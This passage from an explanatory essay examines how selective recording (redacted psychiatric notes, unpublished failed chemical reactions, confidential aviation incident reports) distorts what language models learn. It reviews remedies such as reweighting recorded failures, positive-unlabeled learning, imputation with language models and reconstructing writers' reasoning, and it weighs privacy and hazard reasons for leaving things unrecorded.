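Or it could delete the sentence and close the gap:

> Student, aged 20. Sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends. Next appointment in one week.

The redaction bar's position between the symptoms and the plan suggests that the missing sentence was an assessment. The shortened note looks complete and matches what the psychiatrist would have produced by never writing the suspicion down, so a reader can't tell whether the sentence was deleted or never written.

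Invented numbers can illustrate how much information a black bar adds. As in the earlier example, psychiatrists suspect psychosis in 10% of such patients, but this time they write down every suspicion and the hospital removes them all. The hospital also removes a sentence from 5% of the other notes, perhaps because it names a relative. Out of 1,000 notes, 100 lose a suspicion and 45 lose something else. If the hospital uses black bars, 69% of the 145 notes with a bar are missing a suspicion, and none of the notes without a bar are. If it deletes the text silently, all 1,000 notes look complete, and as far as a reader can tell, each has a 10% chance of missing a suspicion.

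The bar is informative only because the hospital rarely redacts anything else. If the hospital also removed a sentence from half of the other notes, the chance that a bar hid a suspicion would be 18%. To interpret a bar, a reader needs to know what the hospital redacts and how often, just as interpreting silence about an event requires knowing how often people report such events.

Both versions also keep the one-week appointment. Suppose that psychiatrists schedule appointments this soon for 60% of the patients they suspect have psychosis and 10% of the others, and that other redactions are unrelated to the interval. The short interval then multiplies the odds that the psychiatrist suspected psychosis by six.

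| Version of the note | Chance of a suspicion, ignoring the interval | Chance, given the one-week interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence blacked out | 69% | 93% |
| Sentence silently deleted | 10% | 40% |

The AbsenceBench results suggest that a model would find the black bar much more easily than a silent deletion. It is less clear that the model would draw the right conclusion, because the words "Not measured" did not help the coronary-care model until the prompt explained what they meant. The invented notes would make a simple test. A model given the hospital's redaction rates and the psychiatrists' habits should put the chance of a suspicion near 93% for the first note and 40% for the second. If it reached those figures only when given the rates, it could do the calculation but lacked good prior expectations about why people black out a sentence.

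## Attempts to correct for what is missing

Using the prompt to explain what a gap in the record means, as the Columbia researchers did with missing tests, works only if someone already knows what it means, and it leaves the record as selective as before. Other remedies include recording more failures, giving more weight to the few already recorded, and using a model to infer what nobody wrote down.

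### Training on failed experiments

Chemists publish far fewer reactions than they try. According to Haverford College, the chemist Alexander Norquist estimated that a paper on five new compounds might rest on a hundred reactions, only five of which reach other chemists. In 2016 Norquist, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues tested what a computer could learn from the unpublished reactions. They built a database of more than 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including the failures, and trained a program to predict which recipes would produce crystals. They tried the program on ingredients new to the laboratory. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the reactions the program recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose.

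This experiment compared a program with people, so it doesn't show how well the program would have done without the failures. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that failures may also teach a model when to give up a hypothesis. They cite a study of simulated research in which language models could extend known results but consistently overlooked anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They attribute these oversights to the lack of failed tests in training text, but there could be other causes.

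*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on failed reactions improves a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients. The model had already learned from about 396,000 reactions in American patents, which mostly describe successes. The researchers trained it further on reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring of carbon atoms, and they counted a reaction as a failure if the atom ended up in the wrong position.

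In fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate successful reactions. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own predictions, and a second program rewarded those it judged likely to be successful reactions. The second program had been trained on 748 failures as well as the available successes. The table shows how often the model, after each kind of training, predicted the right product for successful reactions it had not seen.

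| Further training | 22 successes available | 220 successes available |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with 748 failures | 58.6% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning didn't improve the model, while reinforcement learning added 3.6 percentage points. With 220 successes, fine-tuning worked better. Failures therefore helped when successes were scarce, but another 198 successes would have helped much more.

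Toniato and colleagues generated the 748 failed reactions by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position, and nobody had carried them out. A list of wrong positions helps to identify the right one by elimination, which a real experiment that leaves the chemicals unreacted would not do. On real screening data, where a failure meant a yield of 1% or less, the gains were 1.4 to 3.4 points. The accuracy figures cover only reactions that work, so a model could improve on this measure and still predict that almost every reaction will succeed.

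Automated laboratories can test many reactions at once and record every result, including failures. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* describes models trained on such data, with up to 100,000 reactions of one type. In that study, the models and PhD-level chemists picked reactions likely to work. At a threshold that caught half the working reactions, 87.1% of the models' picks worked, compared with about 60.8% of the chemists'.

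Most laboratories still have to decide what to write up. Mara Graziani, one of the chemistry study's researchers, thinks chemists already accept the value of failed reactions but have few places to publish them, according to IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate*. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that electronic notebooks would make sharing easier. In psychology, registered reports already address the problem.

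A bare note that an experiment failed may be of little use. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, gives the example of an antibody that shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, or the cells may have produced too little of it, or it may have folded badly. Later measurements can distinguish between these explanations if the original record describes the conditions. Lee proposes labelling each failure as a flawed experiment, a sound experiment with a negative result, or a case where nobody can tell which. Without such labels, Lee warns, large numbers of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them.

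### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has a way to get people to write down their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send accounts of incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, the space agency, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, but has no power to punish anyone itself. NASA staff remove identifying details and publish many of the accounts in a searchable database.

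The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension. These protections encourage people to report, and the public can read what happened without learning who was involved. A similar report from a hospital could explain that two drugs had nearly identical labels without revealing which nurse confused them. A model trained on such accounts could learn how incidents happen, which it could not learn from a count alone.

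The number of reports is a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Suppose the database holds 100 reports of pilots flying at the wrong altitude and 20 of pilots struggling to stay awake. If pilots report half their altitude errors but only 2% of their fatigue episodes, there were 200 altitude errors and 1,000 fatigue episodes. The protection may also skew the reports, because pilots have more to gain from it when they think a controller noticed the mistake. A rise in reports may mean only that more people have heard of the system.

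After analysts combine reports of the same event, their count is still only a minimum for how many events occurred. For some types of incident, another record can show how likely an event was to be reported. Radar data, for example, could show how many altitude errors occurred and therefore what share of them pilots reported, but no comparable instrument counts how many pilots were tired.

### Giving recorded failures more weight

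An analyst who knows the recording probabilities can correct the distortion in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 projects. Managers recorded 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so each recorded success stands for 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, projects and each recorded failure for 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. The 630 recorded successes therefore represent 700 projects and the 60 recorded failures represent 300, which gives the true failure rate of 30%.

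The result depends heavily on the probabilities the analyst assumes. If the analyst thinks managers recorded 30% of failures, the 60 recorded failures represent 200 failed projects, and the estimated failure rate is 22%. If the analyst assumes 10%, they represent 600, and the estimate is 46%. Both estimates are wrong, but 22% is still closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 8.7%, while 46% is much too high.

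Knowing the total number of projects helps catch such mistakes. If an analyst assumes that 30% of failures were recorded, the weighted projects add up to 900 instead of 1,000, so one of the probabilities must be wrong. An analyst who trusts the 90% figure for successes can then correct the figure for failures. If 700 projects succeeded, 300 must have failed, and the 60 recorded failures are 20% of them.

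Weighting becomes unreliable when people record very few failures. If managers recorded only 1% of them, the corpus would contain about three, each representing a hundred failed projects. A chance difference of one recorded failure would move the estimate up to 36% or down to 22%. If managers recorded none, there would be no failures to weight.

A developer could apply this to a language model by giving each failure report 4.5 times the weight of a success report during training, because successes were 4.5 times as likely to be recorded. An ideal model would then learn the 30% failure rate. But the extra weight goes to the failures that people chose to record, which may be unusual. In an earlier version of the example, the corpus contained all 10 spectacular collapses but only 29 of 290 quiet failures. If the developer weighted these 39 cases equally to represent 300 failures, the overall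 failure rate would be right, but the model would learn that 7.7% of projects collapse spectacularly, instead of the true 1%.

Audits can be used to estimate the probability that an event is recorded. In the 2012 audit of American hospitals, staff had reported 40 of 293 harmful events, or about one in seven. Multiplying the reports of every type of harm by 7.3 to correct for this would turn the five reported falls into about 37, although the auditors found only five. The estimate for fluid overload would be zero, although the auditors found 24 cases, because staff had reported none of them. Analysts therefore need a separate probability for each type of harm, and an audit with only a few cases of each type can't estimate these precisely.

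Analysts can also use study registers to estimate how many results are missing. The TESS programme's list of survey experiments showed that researchers published strong results about three times as often as null ones, so an analyst could give each published null result three times the weight. That ratio may not apply elsewhere. As calculated earlier, it would have to be about 30 to one for missing null results alone to explain the surplus of positive results in psychology journals.

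Chemists who have records only of successful reactions can try to infer which others would fail. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats reported high-yield reactions as successes and all untried or unreported ones as unknown. Methods of this kind hide some known successes, called spies, among the unknown reactions and train a program to distinguish the remaining successes from this mixed group. Unknown reactions that score well below the spies are probably failures and can be used as such in training. The method significantly improved predictions in a test on complete screening data altered to imitate the literature's selective reporting. But the spies all come from reported successes, so the program may mistake unreported successes for failures if they look different.

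### Using text about the missing cases

Text about a case is sometimes available even when its outcome is missing. For example, a company may have kept its conversation with a customer who never rated the service. Chen and colleagues have a language model read every conversation, whether or not the customer left a rating, and answer a question such as whether the problem was solved. They call the answer a weak shadow variable. It can be inaccurate, but among customers who would give the same rating and are alike in other known respects, it must not help to predict who leaves a rating.

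In the company example, suppose an outsider has the minutes of meetings for all 1,000 projects, and a model labels each set "trouble" or "no trouble". Among projects with a recorded outcome, the model labels 80% of failures and 10% of successes as trouble. It also labels 199 of the 310 projects without a recorded outcome as trouble. If its labels are equally accurate for both groups, 80% of the hidden failures plus 10% of the hidden successes must equal 199, so 240 of the 310 projects failed. Adding the 60 recorded failures gives the true failure rate of 30%, even though the model missed a fifth of the failures.

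When outcomes have more than two values, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no label usually can't determine a single answer. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the highest and lowest average ratings that fit the data. They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that human annotators had already rated. Language models simulating customers determined how likely each rating was to be missing. The labels narrowed the range of possible average ratings from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint of the narrower range was typically within 0.06 points of the true average.

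Simple factual questions worked best. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave an average range of 0.16 points. Asking the model to imitate the particular customer gave wider ranges than asking for a neutral auditor's view. An imitation can also reflect personality traits that affect whether someone leaves a rating, which would violate the method's condition.

Chen and colleagues could check that condition because they had simulated the missing ratings, but an analyst with real data can't. At the company, managers who hide failures may also write bland minutes. If the model labelled only half of the hidden failures as trouble, the calculation would give a failure rate of 20%. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for increasingly serious violations of the condition, to see how much the answer depends on it.

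This method could help a hospital estimate unreported harm, since patients have charts whether or not anyone files an incident report. It is less useful to someone studying an AI company from outside, because the company holds the transcripts of any unreported incidents.

### Filling in missing values

A language model can also guess each missing value directly, which statisticians call imputation. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, deleted 5, 10 or 20% of the values from 29 tables and compared five language models with six other methods. Twenty of the tables were public datasets on subjects such as heart disease and credit. The other nine contained computer-generated data with no real-world meaning.

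The table below compares the two best language models with MICE, a standard method that repeatedly predicts each column from the others. The numbers are average errors relative to the range of the values, so lower is better. In the rows marked "high values", higher values were more likely to be missing.

| Tables | What was missing | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
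| Public | Random values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Public | High values | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Computer-generated | Random values | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Computer-generated | High values | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The language models did better than MICE on the public tables, but MICE did better on the computer-generated ones when values were missing at random. All three made much larger errors when high values were more likely to be missing, and in that case they did about equally badly on the computer-generated tables.

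The models may have done well on the public tables partly because they had memorized the data. Mangussi and colleagues chose these tables by asking Gemini to suggest 20 datasets. One was Iris, a set of flower measurements used in many tutorials. The researchers deleted values from the copy they gave the models, but the original values were still on the web and may have been in the training data. A model that had memorized them could fill the gaps without inferring anything its training data lacked. Tables published after a model's training data ended would be a better test.

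Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the advantage doesn't extend to private data, but they didn't test any. A hospital's private table would still have columns for age and blood pressure, and a model has learned a good deal about how those are related. The model might therefore do better there than on meaningless numbers, even without having seen the table.

### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

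In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to restore reasoning that writers had left out. They argue that a finished text is a compressed version of the thinking behind it. They used GPT-4o-mini to add the missing background knowledge and reasoning steps to mathematical web pages, then continued pretraining a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on the expanded pages.

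A model trained on pages to which GPT-4o-mini had added reconstructions of the writers' thoughts scored 25.4% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. However, a model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages scored 19.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require reconstructing the writers' thoughts. GPT-4o-mini also contributed mathematical knowledge of its own.

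In another experiment, the small model wrote the missing thoughts itself after a little initial help. It produced several candidates for each passage, favoured those that best explained the text, and trained on the result. Its scores improved over at least three rounds of this process.

Mathematics is well suited to this because the surrounding text often determines the missing step. If two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, a reader can work out that they are 289 and 324. By contrast, a clinical note rarely determines what the psychiatrist was thinking. A model might reasonably add "possible early psychosis" to a note about a withdrawn student with an appointment in one week, but it would also have to estimate how likely that was.

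Selective recording causes errors here too. In the earlier example, psychiatrists suspected psychosis in 10% of such patients, and a one-week interval multiplied the odds by six, giving a 40% chance. If they recorded only one suspicion in ten, the notes would mention it for 1% of patients. A model that started from 1% would estimate 5.7% instead of 40%, even if it interpreted the interval correctly. Training the model on its own reconstructions would then repeat the error in text that looked more complete than the original notes.

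### Whether a model can supply what its corpus lacks

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no document states. For example, it can complete a proof because the premises determine the conclusion, or identify an unnamed city from its distances to enough known cities. In both cases, the corpus would have been different if the fact had been different.

Suppose instead that a corpus would be word for word the same whether or not the psychiatrist had suspected psychosis. Training on it would produce the same model, which would give the same probability in either case. More computing power or longer reasoning can't change that.

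The model could still have a sensible starting probability. If it learned from research elsewhere that psychiatrists suspect psychosis in 10% of such patients, it could assign a 10% chance to each of 1,000 students. Those probabilities would be well calibrated, even though the model couldn't identify the hundred students whom psychiatrists suspected. A good estimate of how often people conceal something therefore requires evidence from outside the selective record, such as research at clinics that record every suspicion, but it doesn't require uncovering any particular secret.

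Asking several models is unlikely to help much if they share the same gaps. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses based on recent papers. For materials science papers, ten proposals from one model contained the equivalent of about 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten proposals from ten different models contained only 3.6. The similarity may come from later training as well as shared text, but whatever the cause, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

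Bisht and colleagues argue that neither more published papers nor better searching can restore what scientists never published. They give the example of battery materials that several laboratories may have tried and quietly abandoned. An AI system with access to a laboratory could repeat the experiment and discover the failure, though this would take money and time that a published failure would have saved. Experiments cannot recover some unrecorded knowledge, such as what a psychiatrist thought about one student in March.

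### Reasons to leave things unrecorded

A fuller record can harm the people in it. If the psychiatrist writes down a suspicion of psychosis and later drops it, the next doctor may still treat the student as someone who probably has it. An insurer or employer who obtained the record might do the same. Removing the name may not protect the student, since a rare combination of age, illness and town can identify someone. The pilot's account of flying at the wrong altitude is easier to anonymize because it contains little about the pilot's life.

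Companies have different reasons for not publishing failed experiments. Competitors would learn what not to try without paying for the experiment themselves. Lee mentions intellectual property, competition and the extra work of writing up failures as practical problems that the proposal to publish them doesn't solve. Companies could release results after a delay, or share them only with other companies that contribute. This would reduce the disadvantage, but it would also delay or limit what public models learn.

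Some failures are dangerous to publish. A list of unsuccessful attempts to make a virus spread more easily would help the next person who tries avoid repeating them. Developers who filter such material from training data deliberately leave a gap in the model's knowledge, and weighting or reconstructing the missing text would defeat the purpose of the filter.

Many of these harms come from details, but correcting a rate mainly requires counts. For example, a group of clinics could publish that psychiatrists suspected early psychosis in 100 of 1,000 patients and later dropped the suspicion in 60 of those cases. Those figures could be used to correct a model's estimates without identifying the patients. Clinicians would still have to count the suspicions, but they could keep an anonymous tally separate from patients' records. A count from only a few patients might still identify someone, so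 small clinics would need to combine their figures.

### Whether openness makes people write less

Publishing records could backfire if people respond by leaving out more. In research on patients' access to their notes, many clinicians said they had become less candid, but comparisons of the notes themselves found only small and inconsistent changes. A public database might have a stronger effect than giving each patient access to their own notes, particularly if it named the writers.

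Even if people wrote less, public readers could still benefit. Suppose the company's private project reviews cover 90% of successes and 80% of failures. Staff who rely on them would estimate a failure rate of 27.6%, close to the true 30%, while the public, who see only the selective reports, would estimate 8.7%. If the company announces that it will publish all future reviews, managers may cover only 40% of failures. Everyone would then estimate 16%. The public's estimate would improve, but the company's own would get much worse, which could make it harder to prevent the next failure.

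The effect probably depends on what people expect to happen to them. Aviation reporting programs publish accounts but protect the people who write them, and people continue to send in reports. This suggests that fear of punishment matters more than publication, although pilots who would never report a mistake don't appear in the database.

Hospitals could test this by randomly assigning departments to one of three rules for incident reports: keep them confidential, publish them without names, or publish them with the department's name. Reviewers who didn't know the assignments would then search patients' charts for harm, as the federal auditors did, and calculate what share of it staff had reported. If anonymous publication left that share unchanged but naming departments reduced it, hospitals could publish anonymous accounts without losing reports. The reviewers would also need to compare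 how much the reports explained, because staff might file as many reports but leave out the reasons for the errors.
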